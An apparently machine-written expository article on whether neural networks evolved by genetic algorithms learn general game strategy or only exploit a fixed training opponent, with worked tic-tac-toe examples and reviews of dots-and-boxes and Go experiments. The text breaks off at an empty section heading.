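# Whether neural networks trained by genetic algorithms learn general game strategy or only exploit a fixed opponent

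## How a genetic algorithm trains a network to play a game

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by keeping a population of candidates, selecting the better ones, and recombining and mutating them to make new candidates. Since about 1990, researchers have used genetic algorithms to set the weights of neural networks, a practice called neuroevolution, and games have been one of the main ways to test it. The earliest games used were classical board games, according to *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014).

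The algorithm needs a score for each candidate network, which researchers call its fitness. In a game, the natural choice is the number of wins against some opponent. Suppose the opponent is a single program, and after several hundred rounds of selection the best network wins 95 of every 100 games against it. That win rate doesn't show whether the network has learned general strategy. It may make good moves that would work against anybody, or it may have settled into a line of play that this one program always answers badly, in which case it may lose to the next opponent it meets.

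### From a board to a move

A feed-forward network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. Numbers describing the board enter at the input nodes. Each node in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. The layer after that does the same with those results. No connection runs backwards, so the network has no memory. A given board produces the same outputs regardless of the opponent or what happened earlier in the game.

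Weaver and Bossomaier (1996), in *Evolution of Neural Networks to Play the Game of Dots-and-Boxes*, used a small network. In dots-and-boxes, two players take turns joining neighbouring dots on a grid, and a player who draws the fourth side of a box scores a point and must move again. A board of three boxes by three has 24 possible lines. The network has 24 input nodes, one per line, each of which receives 1 if the line has been drawn and 0 if it has not. It also has nine hidden nodes, the same as the number of boxes, and 24 output nodes, one per line. To choose a move, the surrounding program excludes the lines already drawn and picks the one with the highest output from the rest, breaking ties at random. The program must exclude drawn lines because an untrained network has not learned the rules. Lucas and Kendall (2006), in *Evolutionary Computation and Games*, remark that even picking a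 legal move is a challenge for a network of this kind.

A network that ranks moves directly is a move selector. The other common design is a position evaluator, which outputs a single number for how promising a position is and leaves the choice of move to a search program. The search tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a set depth. It uses the network to score only the positions at the end of these lines, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Blondie24, a checkers program whose network had 5,046 evolved weights, often searched ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). According to Risi and Togelius, move selectors for board games have generally been weaker than evaluators.

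The two designs give different evidence about what a network has learned. Search finds many tactics on its own, so an evaluator's wins are partly due to the search. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a large language model wrote the weights of ten game-playing networks from the rules alone, with no training. An opponent given the same evaluation plus two plies of search won every game. A move selector plays without search, so any skill it shows comes from its weights.

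### One generation

The algorithm works on a genome, which for a network of fixed shape is a list of its weights. Weaver and Bossomaier encoded their network's 432 weights and 33 thresholds as 10-bit integers, each representing one of 1,024 evenly spaced values between −64 and +64, which makes a genome of 4,650 bits. Any string of that length decodes to a working network, so the algorithm can cut and alter genomes without producing one that fails to run.

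They kept a population of 100 networks. In one version, the networks trained against a fixed opponent, meaning a player whose strategy does not change during training, even if some of its moves are random. Each network played ten two-game matches against this opponent, moving first in one game of each match. It earned one point for winning both games of a match, half a point for winning one, and nothing for losing both. A network's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score, after a rescaling that gave the best network about a tenth of the next generation.

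The algorithm made new genomes from the parents in two steps. With probability 0.6, it cut a pair of parents at the same random point and swapped the parts after the cut, which is called crossover. It then flipped each bit with a small probability, 0.005 in some runs and 0.00072 in others, or about 23 and 3 flipped bits per genome respectively. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes its value by 0.125, while flipping the highest changes it by 64, half the entire range. The algorithm also copied the best genome of each generation into the next unchanged. The new hundred genomes then played their own matches, and the cycle repeated. Runs commonly last for hundreds or thousands of generations.

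Crossover combines parents' skills less reliably than the biological analogy suggests. Reordering the nine hidden nodes doesn't change how the network plays, so every network has 362,880 equivalent genomes. Two parents that play identically may store the same skills in different places, and a child that takes half its genome from each can inherit one skill twice and miss another.

The details vary between experiments. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a recent textbook on neuroevolution, describes a simpler scheme in which the best 20 of 100 sets of weights survive and are used to produce the other 80. In *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolved chess networks, each of 20 networks plays 20 games, the top half survives, and crossover produces three quarters of the replacements.

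### What the score leaves out

Twenty games of dots-and-boxes on the small board take 480 moves, since a game ends only when no line is left to draw. The genetic algorithm receives none of those moves, only one score per network, with 21 possible values from 0 to 10. If a network made a terrible early move that its opponent didn't exploit, the weights behind that move survive with the rest of the genome. Good moves add nothing to the score if the network then loses the game through one late slip. Blondie24's training feedback was just as sparse. According to Lucas and Kendall, the program received only whether it had won or lost, not by how much.

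*The Basics*, the textbook's second chapter, compares this situation to receiving a disappointingly low annual bonus with no explanation. Other training methods learn more from each game. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the predicted value of a position towards the value predicted one move later, so the network can learn from every move. Szubert and colleagues (2009) say this is why it generally learns faster than evolution based on final results, though they add that well-tuned evolution can eventually overtake it in some domains. In the chess study cited above, individual moves also affect the score, because three fifths of a network's fitness comes from how often its moves agree with those of a built-in reference player. Only a fifth comes from its win rate.

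Weaver and Bossomaier did not score individual moves because that would mean deciding beforehand what a good move is, and the network would then learn to play the way its designers think is best. Evolution from results alone can find strategies that nobody thought of, but it has no way to reject a silly strategy that wins.

### Where the opponents come from

The algorithm selects networks only by their results, so the choice of opponent matters a great deal. The simplest choice is one fixed program. Lucas and Kendall point out that its strength has to suit the population, because if it beats every random network, or loses to every one, the scores barely differ and selection can't favor the better networks. They suggest making a strong program move at random with some probability, tuned so that a member of the current population has an even chance of winning. Randomness also helps with a second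 problem they raise, that deterministic players may explore too few games. A memoryless network and a program without randomness will replay the same game whenever the same side starts, so twenty games between them provide no more information than two, one with each side starting.

A researcher can instead play each network against a pool of programs and add up the results. A trick that works on only one program earns only part of the available score. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolved game strategies using language models rather than a genetic algorithm on network weights. It trained the strategies against five opponents and tested them on five others that had no part in training or selection. At least one of the methods it compared did worse on the new five, so a pool of that size does not rule out overfitting.

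The remaining source of opponents is the population itself. In coevolution, fitness comes from games against other evolving players, so nobody has to write an opponent. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, used coevolution for Go for that reason. The opponents are weak at first, when every network is close to random, and get stronger as the population improves. But because fitness is relative to the other players, a network can raise it by exploiting weaknesses in the current candidates. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, also from the textbook, warns of this and recommends keeping earlier candidates as additional opponents.

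Some recent systems fall between these arrangements. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over programs, not network weights, in which candidates play one fixed opponent until progress levels off. The champion then becomes the fixed opponent for the next stage. The paper's stated concern is that candidates would otherwise adapt to one opponent's particular flaws.

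### General strategy and exploitation

To ask whether a network has learned the game or only its opponent, one needs definitions that an experiment can check. For a small game without chance or hidden information, Garrido Merchán supplies the main ingredient. Every position $s$ has a value $v(s)$ for the player about to move, assuming perfect play by both sides from then on: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a forced loss. Write $T(s,a)$ for the position that results from move $a$. The move is sound if

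$$-v(T(s,a)) = v(s).$$

The minus sign is there because the other player moves next, and what is good for one side is bad for the other. A sound move preserves the position's value for the player who makes it. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the position after an opening move in the centre is a draw, and a reply in a corner keeps it one. A reply in the middle of an edge is unsound because it lets the opener force a win. Against a program that never finds the winning continuation, the edge reply does no harm, so counting wins will not reveal that it is unsound.

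*General strategy* means sound moves in positions and against opponents that the network did not meet in training. *Exploitation* means success that depends on one opponent's habits and fades against a different opponent of similar strength. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can check directly whether the network's moves are sound, position by position, but in larger games nobody can calculate $v$, so researchers have to infer soundness from results against held-out opponents.

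A network can learn general strategy only if it is able to represent it. Feed-forward networks can represent perfect play for some small board games. Six of Garrido Merchán's ten networks, including those for tic-tac-toe and a small dots-and-boxes board, choose a sound move in every reachable position. They do this partly by storing exceptions to their rules, about 18 per thousand positions for tic-tac-toe and about 136 for dots-and-boxes. An evolved network with nine hidden nodes may be too small to do the same.

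*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an extreme case of exploitation from a 1997 class competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe at the University of Texas at Austin. The board was infinite, and one entry used an evolved move selector whose output coding allowed it to choose very distant squares. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because rival programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. This took no skill at five-in-a-row, yet it worked on more than one opponent because several of them stored the board in the same way. A network that beats new opponents may therefore still be exploiting a flaw they share with the ones it trained against.

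Most networks fall somewhere between that entry and a perfect player, and a single network can show both kinds of success. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a poker network evolved against only four crude opponents: one always raised, one always called, one always folded, and one played by the raw strength of its hand. The network then beat Slumbot, the best open-source poker program of the time, so it generalised by any ordinary standard. But part of the network modelled the opponent, and that part had evolved to recognise the four crude habits whenever Slumbot showed one of them. Some of the skill that carried over to Slumbot was therefore skill at exploiting habits. A board-game network without memory can combine the two more simply, by blocking every threat of a kind that its training opponent makes and overlooking a kind that this opponent never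 tries.

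## Theory: what a single fixed opponent rewards

A two-player game is hard because the right move depends on the other player's reply, which can be any legal move. Fixing the opponent's strategy removes that freedom and makes its replies part of the environment, so the learner faces a one-player problem.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) states that when every player but one follows a fixed policy, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the remaining player. In such a process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the player's action. Here, those probabilities come from the other players' fixed policies.

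### The best response can be a bad move

Under perfect play, the value of a position can be written in terms of the positions two moves later:

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_b v(T(T(s,a),b)),$$

where $a$ is the move, $b$ is the reply, and $v$ and $T$ are defined as before. The minimum is there because a perfect opponent picks the reply that hurts most. A fixed opponent instead picks $b$ with some set probability $o(b)$, which depends on the position in front of it. The value to the learner becomes

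$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_b o(b)\, V(T(T(s,a),b)).$$

In both formulas, a move that ends the game takes the value of the result. Against a fixed opponent, an average over its replies, weighted by how likely it is to make each one, replaces the minimum over all replies. A strategy that picks the maximising move in every position is a best response, meaning that no other strategy scores higher against this opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that when the opponent's strategy is fixed throughout, backward induction finds a best response in a single pass from the ends of the game to the start.

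An average is never lower than the minimum of the same values, so $V(s)$ is at least $v(s)$. Any surplus comes from the opponent's mistakes, and a best response exploits them even when that requires an unsound move.

In tic-tac-toe, the best response to a fixed opponent can be a move that loses against competent play. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and a program always opens at 1. The only sound reply is 5, the centre, after which the program plays perfectly and draws. If the learner replies at 9, though, the program fills the lowest-numbered empty square on every later turn. A good player would beat 9 by taking 3, which forces a block at 2, and then 7, which creates two ways to complete a line. This program takes 2 instead. The learner blocks at 3, the program takes 4, and the learner wins with 6, completing the right-hand column. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* gives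 another example, in which a player knowingly makes a suboptimal reply because the opponent will then lose.

Finding such weaknesses can be much easier than learning the game. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, built Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits. To measure how far an opponent could exploit Solly, they froze it and trained new networks solely to beat it. They argue that a compact network is enough because freezing the opponent turns the game into a one-player problem. Their network had three hidden layers of 64 nodes, and making the layers four times as large did not improve its results. In the two-player game, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players but only 44% of 1,000 hands against the network trained to exploit it.

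The Diplomacy researchers ran a similar test on a faster, weaker copy of their own program. The agent trained to exploit that copy scored at least 42% in a seven-player game where an equal share is about 14%.

### A perfect record at tic-tac-toe

A simpler opponent always takes the lowest-numbered empty square. The network trained against it ignores the board and takes the first empty square in a fixed order of preference: 5, 3, 7, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. A feed-forward network can do this with every weight at zero, because the thresholds of the nine output nodes rank the squares and the surrounding program rules out the occupied ones.

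When the network moves first, it takes 5 and the opponent takes 1. The network takes 3, the opponent takes 2, and the network takes 7, completing the 3-5-7 diagonal. When the network moves second, the opponent opens at 1 and the network takes 5. The opponent takes 2, the network takes 3, the opponent takes 4, and the network takes 7 to win on the same diagonal.

The network won both games, which is the highest possible score, and all six of its moves were sound. In the second game, 5 was the only sound reply to a corner opening, 3 blocked the top row, and 7 won one move before the opponent could complete the left column. The network played 3 and 7 because they were next in its order of preference, though someone watching might well conclude that it had learned to block.

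Suppose the network moves first against an opponent that can block. The network takes 5 and the opponent takes 1. The network then takes 3, threatening to win at 7, and the opponent blocks there. The opponent now holds 1 and 7 and threatens to win at 4. The network's next preferences, 7 and 1, are already taken, so it takes 2, and the opponent wins at 4.

A single change would have prevented the loss. A *repaired network* has the same preferences as the original, the *list network*, except that it takes 4 on that one board. It draws against an opponent who keeps blocking. Against the training opponent, it plays exactly as the list network does and wins both games. The genetic algorithm therefore gives the two networks the same fitness and does not select for the better one.

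### Six scored decisions

Because neither player uses chance or memory, they can only repeat the two games above. In tic-tac-toe, the network makes at most five moves when it goes first and four when it goes second. At most nine of its decisions, and only six in this example, therefore affect its score, however many games the researcher runs.

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, counting rotations and reflections separately. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) contains all 958 boards on which a game can end, which leaves 4,520 where a player still has to move. The list network would never reach most of these, because its own moves rule them out. Playing both first and second against every possible opponent, it would have to choose a move on 227 different boards, and training scored its choices on six of them.

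The other 221 choices aren't necessarily bad. The same weights determine a network's play on every board, so weights that suit the six scored boards may happen to suit others too. But the algorithm doesn't select for this, so if a mutation ruins play on an unscored board and leaves play on the six unchanged, the algorithm can't select against it.

Chance in a game exposes the learner to a wider range of situations, though not necessarily evenly. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained networks for a four-player card game in which the deal varies. One network trained only against a deterministic rule-based player called Smart, and another trained against its own current version. With unlimited training, the first should do at least as well against Smart, since nothing can outscore a best response. But it won 37.8% of games against three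 copies of Smart, while the self-play network won 43.5%. An even share is 25%. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps steering games into the same narrow part of the game tree, so the learner explores too little. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the learning method was not a genetic algorithm. Still, the result suggests that training against a fixed opponent may not be the best way to learn to beat even that opponent.

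### All the weight on one opponent

The missing incentive is easy to see in a formula from Chong, Tiňo and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*. They define the generalisation performance of a strategy $i$ as its average result against all $M$ possible opponents, weighted by how likely it is to meet each one:

$$G_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} P(j)\, G_i(j).$$

Here $G_i(j)$ is the result of $i$ against opponent $j$, and $P(j)$ is the probability of meeting $j$. Training on a single opponent $k$ sets $P(k)$ to 1 and every other probability to 0. The sum reduces to one term, $G_i(k)$, so a loss to any other opponent doesn't lower it.

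Suppose the list network and its repaired version always move first, and meet the lowest-square opponent with probability $w$ and the blocking opponent with probability $1-w$. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The list network's expected score is $w$. The repaired network's is $w + (1-w)/2$. The difference is

$$\frac{1-w}{2},$$

which is zero only when $w = 1$, the case of a single training opponent. If even a tenth of the games were against the blocker, the repaired network would lead by 0.05 points a game. That is a small advantage, but one that selection can act on.

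The probabilities assigned to the opponents affect what the average rewards. A deterministic strategy for tic-tac-toe specifies one move for every position. Giving all such strategies equal weight is the same as playing one opponent who chooses uniformly at random among the legal moves at every turn. Most of these strategies are terrible, so a network can achieve a high average mainly by punishing blunders. To reward sound play, the researcher has to give substantial weight to opponents who punish unsound moves.

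### What random moves add

The usual way to keep players from repeating the same game is to add randomness. In *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) train Othello players by self-play and force a random move with a certain probability at each turn. Another common method is to start each game from a random opening.

If the lowest-square opponent picks a random empty square on one move in ten, it can reach the winning sequence by chance. It wins by holding squares 1 and 7 after two moves and then taking 4. Against the list network, this happens in about one game in forty when the network moves first. In ten such games, the chance that it happens at least once is about 22%, so the flaw can now affect the score but usually won't.

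The opponent still has no plan. It takes square 7 by accident, not to block, then returns to taking the lowest empty square, which happens to be the winning move. A trap that requires two particular departures from this rule is far rarer. With six squares empty, the chance of one particular random move is one in sixty, so two in a row happen roughly once in several thousand games. Random openings are similarly limited, because they put the network in unfamiliar positions but the opponent continues from each one in its usual way.

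In the sum above, occasional random moves spread the weight over many opponents, most of whom play nearly the same game. This can be too little variety, and in Othello evolved players still specialised against a fixed opponent whose moves were partly random. Epstein, in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, concluded more generally that variety from random choice was unreliable preparation and that repeated practice along the same few high-quality paths was too narrow. Epstein's results favoured a broad range of experience, with play at many levels.

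Opponents with different strategies can provide that range. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares training recipes for a card game with chance and hidden information. In one recipe, A-plus, agents kept playing a set of fixed opponents with very different styles, as well as saved copies of themselves. These opponents made up nearly 60% of the games late in training, about twice the share in one of the rival recipes. A-plus agents did best against all four outside players (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models) but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. A recipe can thus be the best against one set of opponents and among the worst against another, as one would expect from a weighted sum.

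### Three meanings of a good player

Whether the list network is a success depends on what the researcher wanted. Szubert and colleagues use the term *solution concept* for a rule that separates solutions from other candidates. Three solution concepts matter here.

A best response solves the problem of beating one particular opponent. The list network wins every game against that opponent, so it is already a solution.

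Under the maximum expected score criterion, the best player is the one with the highest average score against opponents drawn from a stated distribution. Szubert and colleagues call this the most intuitive goal for games, and it corresponds to the generalisation performance in Chong's formula. The repaired network scores higher than the list network on this criterion whenever the blocker might appear.

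Minimax asks for the best result in the worst case. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) sets this out with a table of payoffs $M$, in which $M_{i,j}$ is the first player's reward when that player uses strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Each player may also mix strategies, choosing among them with fixed probabilities, written as $p$ for the first player and $q$ for the second. The value of the game is what the first player can guarantee:

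$$v = \max_p \min_q\, p^\top M q.$$

The exploitability of a particular $p$ is the gap between that guarantee and its own worst result:

$$v - \min_q\, p^\top M q.$$

If a draw counts as ½, the value of tic-tac-toe is ½. The list network can lose when it moves first, so its exploitability as first player is ½, the largest possible.

The repaired network's exploitability is also ½, because it has other flaws. If the opponent replies to 5 with 8 and then blocks at 7, the network takes 1 and the opponent wins at 9. Exploitability measures only the worst case, so it doesn't improve until the last losing line is gone. It is therefore a demanding standard for a finished player, but it can miss progress in a partly trained one. It also doesn't measure how well a player exploits weak opponents. A player that always draws when moving first has zero exploitability, even if it passes up easy wins.

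Researchers who train a network against one fixed program are pursuing the first of these goals. If they hope for a generally good player, they are relying on the best response to that program also being good by one of the other two standards.

### Opponents who are too strong or too weak

A weak program rewards flawed play, whereas a perfect one would punish every unsound move that changed the result. But a perfect opponent also beats almost every new network, which is the mismatch in strength that Lucas and Kendall warn about.

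A network that beats a very strong program in one game in 500 is twice as successful as one that wins one game in 1,000, but if each plays twenty games, both will win none about 94% of the time, and the choice between them is then random. Against a weaker opponent, which the better network beats in 60% of games and the other in 40%, the better network will have more wins after twenty games each almost nine times in ten.

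The scoring rule can make this problem worse. For simplicity, Chong and colleagues count a tie as a loss for both sides. No network can then score against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, so a perfect network does no better than a random one. Giving credit for draws would distinguish the perfect network, but it helps little at the start of training, when few networks can manage a draw.

A perfect opponent also never makes mistakes. Unless training uses random moves or special starting positions, the network never encounters the positions that follow a mistake, and its score doesn't reflect whether it can exploit one. A network that can draw against the perfect player might still fail to beat a beginner.

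Weak opponents cause the opposite problem. Once the list network has won both games, no improvement can raise its score. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes the same point about training against old versions of an agent: games against much weaker opponents provide little to learn from. It describes a matching rule that chooses opponents in proportion to

$$x(1-x),$$

where $x$ is the agent's chance of winning. The expression is largest when $x$ is ½ and falls to zero when either side is certain to win. Another version uses $(1-x)^p$, where the exponent $p$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing past opponents by performance, since some are too strong to learn from and others too weak.

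Scores stay informative when the opponent and the population are well matched in strength, but which strategies score well still depends on how the opponent plays. Two opponents may each win half their games against a population and still have quite different weaknesses.

### When one opponent could be enough

In a small game, a single opponent would be enough if it played perfectly and games started from every position. In tic-tac-toe, this means starting a game from each of the 4,520 positions where a move is due, with the network moving first. If the network gets the result $v(s)$ from every starting position, all its moves are sound, because a perfect opponent would turn any unsound first move into a worse result. These starting positions also restore the selection signal, because some are one move from the end of the game, where even a poor network will sometimes find the winning square.

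The variety here comes entirely from the starting positions. A population of 100 networks would need 452,000 games per generation, which is practical for tic-tac-toe. Othello has around $10^{28}$ positions, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the network would have to generalize to the rest from features the positions share.

A small network has no room to store a separate answer for every position, but this favors learning general strategy only if exploiting the opponent takes a larger network than playing well. The list network, which beat the lowest-square opponent with nine thresholds, is about as small as a network can be, while Garrido Merchán's sound tic-tac-toe network also needed its stored exceptions. Exploitation is more likely to require the larger network when the opponent is strong and varies its play, since no short list of moves will beat it. Even then,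 the network must be large enough to represent good play.

The choice of opponent can matter a good deal. In an experiment from *GIFT* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a 75% success rate at tic-tac-toe after training against Qwen3-14B, compared with 46% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash. *GIFT* attributes the gain to Qwen being the stronger opponent and suggests that it encouraged more robust strategies. That may be right, but success rates alone can't separate the effect of Qwen's strength from that of its habits. Separating them would require examining the trained model's moves or testing it against players with other habits.

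## Experiments on small boards: dots-and-boxes, Go and tic-tac-toe

Weaver and Bossomaier trained populations of the same small dots-and-boxes network in four ways, two with a fixed opponent and two with coevolution. They then tested all four populations against the same two programs, which had different playing habits. They presented the study in 1996 and posted it online in 1998.

### Two programs to measure against

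The board was three boxes by three. Nine boxes can't be split evenly, so every game has a winner. One of the two programs draws a random legal line on every turn. The other, the box completer, draws the fourth side of a box whenever it can and looks no further ahead.

Games between the programs provide a scale for judging the networks. The box completer beat the random player in 99.63% of 200,000 games, so a player with no skill would win about one game in 270 against it. A network that had learned only to complete boxes would win about half. Weaver and Bossomaier also describe a slightly deeper strategy, which avoids drawing the third side of a box because the opponent could then complete it. This strategy beats the box completer in 83.83% of games. They didn't train or test the networks against it, but its win rate indicates how much there was still to learn beyond completing boxes.

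Good human players of dots-and-boxes sometimes refuse a box, because late in the game the extra move that comes with it can give the opponent a whole row of others. A network that had learned to take every box would have to unlearn that habit to play as well as they do.

### Four ways to score a network

Two of the populations trained directly against the programs, one against the random player and the other against the box completer. Each network played the ten two-game matches described earlier, for a total of 2,000 games per generation.

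Another population used a round-robin tournament, in which every network played a two-game match against each of the other 99, with the same scoring. This is the most thorough way to rank a population, but it takes 9,900 games per generation.

In the last population, the reward for beating an opponent depended on how many others had also beaten it. Each generation, the algorithm randomly picked 25 of the 100 networks as targets and, for each target, 33 networks as challengers. Weaver and Bossomaier call the targets antigens and the challengers antibodies. Each challenger played two games against its target, so a generation took 1,650 games. For each target, the successful challengers divided 33 points, each getting four shares for winning both games or one share for winning only one.

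Suppose two challengers win both games against a target, three win one game each, and the other 28 win none. The 33 available points are split into 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11 shares, worth 3 points each. The double winners get 12 points each, and the three single winners get 3 each. If the target were so weak that 30 challengers beat it twice and the rest won nothing, there would be 120 shares, and each winner would get only 1.1 points. A challenger that won a single game against a target no one else could beat would get all 33 points.

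This scoring method, called fitness sharing, protects a network that can beat an opponent few others can beat, even if it loses most of its other matches. Under round-robin scoring, the same network would rank near the bottom and probably leave no offspring. Weaver and Bossomaier were concerned that without fitness sharing, the population would cluster around one style of play. Every network would then train against near-copies of itself, which is not much more varied than training against a fixed program.

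### The two result graphs

At intervals during training, Weaver and Bossomaier saved each population and had every network in it play at least 300 games against each program. Their graphs show the best network in each population over 500,000 training games.

| Training | Best network against the random player | Best network against the box completer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent: random player | Learned quickly, levelled off at nearly 90% wins | No improvement |
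| Fixed opponent: box completer | Least improvement of the four | Best of the four, but under 14% wins |
| Coevolution: round-robin | Gained about 10 percentage points | No improvement |
| Coevolution: fitness sharing | Learned fastest, levelled off just above 90% | About half the rate of the best population |

Both populations trained against a fixed opponent became specialists. The one trained against the random player learned to beat it but made no progress against the box completer. The one trained against the box completer did best against that program but hardly improved against the random player, so its skills did not carry over even to a far weaker opponent.

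The population with fitness sharing never played against the random player or the box completer in training. It still did slightly better against the random player than the population trained only against that player, and it was the only population besides the specialist to make any progress against the box completer.

### Does this count as generalisation?

Weaver and Bossomaier conclude that coevolution with fitness sharing produces networks whose skill generalises well to new opponents. The ranking in the table supports only the weaker claim that these networks generalised better than the other three populations. They still played poorly and had not learned much strategy. They won fewer than 7% of games against the box completer, while a network that knew only how to complete boxes would have won about 50%. Against the random player they won 90% of games, compared with 99.63% for the box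 completer.

The specialist was also weak. With a win rate below 14%, it had not mastered box completion and was far from a best response to its opponent. Weaver and Bossomaier didn't analyse individual games, so it's unclear what the specialist had learned to exploit.

The box completer may also have been too strong for beginners. If untrained networks played no better than the random player, the first generation would win about seven of its 2,000 games and roughly 93 of the 100 networks would win none, so selection would depend mostly on luck. Weaver and Bossomaier gave every network a bonus of a millionth of a point because their selection method can't handle a population whose scores are all zero. The specialist's failure against the random player could therefore be due to training against a poorly matched opponent as well as to training against only one.

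Each curve shows a single run, which the paper describes as typical, with no measure of how much runs varied. Weaver and Bossomaier report that the same ranking held at a higher mutation rate. Picking the best of 100 networks also inflates the figures. If all 100 had a true win rate of 3% and each played 300 games, the luckiest would appear to win between 5% and 6%. This inflation affects all four populations, so it distorts the absolute win rates more than the ranking.

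The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fitness sharing. The graphs measure progress in games rather than generations, and by the end the round-robin population had gone through only about 50 generations, compared with about 300 for the population with fitness sharing. The two methods also rewarded a double win differently. In early tests, the four-to-one ratio of shares had worked significantly better than two-to-one, so this may account for some of the difference in results. A fair test would switch off fitness sharing and leave everything else unchanged.

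The network was large enough to complete boxes, so its size does not explain the poor play. Weaver and Bossomaier describe how to build a box completer by hand with one hidden node per box. Each node takes the four sides of its box as input and switches on when at least three are drawn. It then raises the outputs for all four sides, and because the surrounding program excludes lines already drawn, the network picks the missing one. On this board, the design needs only 72 of the evolved network's 432 weights, with the rest set to zero.

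The genetic algorithm is unlikely to find such a network, because zero is only one of the 1,024 values each weight can take. Weaver and Bossomaier also tried backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. They trained networks on about 7,250 positions labelled with the number of boxes each move would complete, but the best of these networks played worse than the best evolved ones. Neither training method found the weights for the strategy, although the network could represent it.

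### Go against one program

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and a group that surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, can't be captured. The full board has 19 lines each way, but beginners often learn on smaller boards.

In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks against Wally, a simple public program. Their method, SANE, evolves a population of individual hidden nodes alongside a population of blueprints that list which nodes to combine into a network. Fitness was the difference in score, summed over several games, so a network could raise its fitness by losing by a smaller margin. This avoids some of the trouble Weaver and Bossomaier had with early scores of zero.

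The networks took an average of 20 generations to learn to beat Wally in 75% of games on a 5×5 board, 50 on a 7×7 board and 260 on a 9×9 board. They moved first and gave Wally no points in compensation.

Richards and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned Go or only how to beat Wally. On the 7×7 board, they evolved one network against ordinary Wally and another against a version weakened by making a random legal move one time in ten. The first network learned to beat ordinary Wally very quickly, but it lost easily to the weakened version and even lost some games to a player that moved entirely at random. The second took more generations to train, but it beat Wally at various levels of randomness, including none, and never lost to the random player.

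The first Go network reliably beat its training opponent but lost when that opponent's play was slightly disturbed. Richards and colleagues conclude that it had learned tricks and simple sequences of moves. This is a much purer case of exploitation than the one in dots-and-boxes, and the network resembles the list network in the tic-tac-toe example.

Making one in ten of Wally's moves random was enough to prevent memorisation, but any weakness in Wally's play still showed in the other nine. In one game, the network had a group in the corner that should have died. It threatened to capture a single white stone nearby. Wally should have ignored the threat and killed the group, but it defended the stone, and the network used its next move to save the group. Because Wally was its only source of information about Go, the network learned to value any group that Wally couldn't kill.

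Richards and colleagues thought that training against a variety of programs would discourage such tricks, because the programs would be less likely to share a flaw. There weren't enough free Go programs to try this, so they made Wally harder to beat instead. After the networks had learned to win when moving first, evolution continued with Wally moving first. The networks needed another 130 generations to win 75% of games again. At that level, a network could give Wally two extra stones at the start and still win 45% of games. Networks can therefore improve a good deal more against a fixed opponent if the games get harder. But Wally doesn't play any better with extra stones, so the networks still never faced the moves that a stronger player would make.

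### Coevolution in Go

Lubberts and Miikkulainen used the same evolutionary method without an outside opponent. They ran most of their experiments on a 5×5 board, with the same settings Richards and colleagues had used for that board: 2,000 hidden nodes, 200 blueprints, and 100 hidden nodes in each network.

Two populations of networks evolved against each other. Hosts had to play well against as many opponents as possible, while parasites only had to find a weakness in some host. The parasites were meant to provide a varied set of tests. If one population got ahead, the other received extra points, one at a time, to keep the games close enough for the results to be informative.

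The training used three techniques from Rosin and Belew, who had tried them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. According to lecture slides by Hester, a run in those experiments stopped once it reached perfect play.

The first technique, competitive fitness sharing, works much like the scheme in dots-and-boxes. The fitness of player $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \frac{1}{N_j},$$

where $X_i$ is the set of opponents that $i$ defeated and $N_j$ is the number of times opponent $j$ lost. A host that beats four parasites, each of which loses to ten hosts, gets 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. A host that beats only one parasite, but is the only host to do so, gets 1. Its offspring can then spread whatever it knows about that parasite through the population.

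Shared sampling reduces the number of games by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the player that won the most games in the previous generation, then adds the player that did best against the opponents the first one failed to beat, and so on. If parasite A beat hosts 1 to 6, B beat hosts 1 to 5, and C beat only hosts 7 and 8, a sample of two would consist of A and C. B has more wins than C, but only against hosts that A also beat.

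The hall of fame stores the best player from every past generation, and each new network plays a random sample of them as well as current opponents. Without it, a population could lose the ability to beat an old strategy once that strategy had died out, and the scores would not show the loss. Lubberts and Miikkulainen chose the hall of fame's members by number of wins rather than shared fitness, because a network can get a high shared fitness by beating just one unusual opponent.

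### Eighteen generations against five

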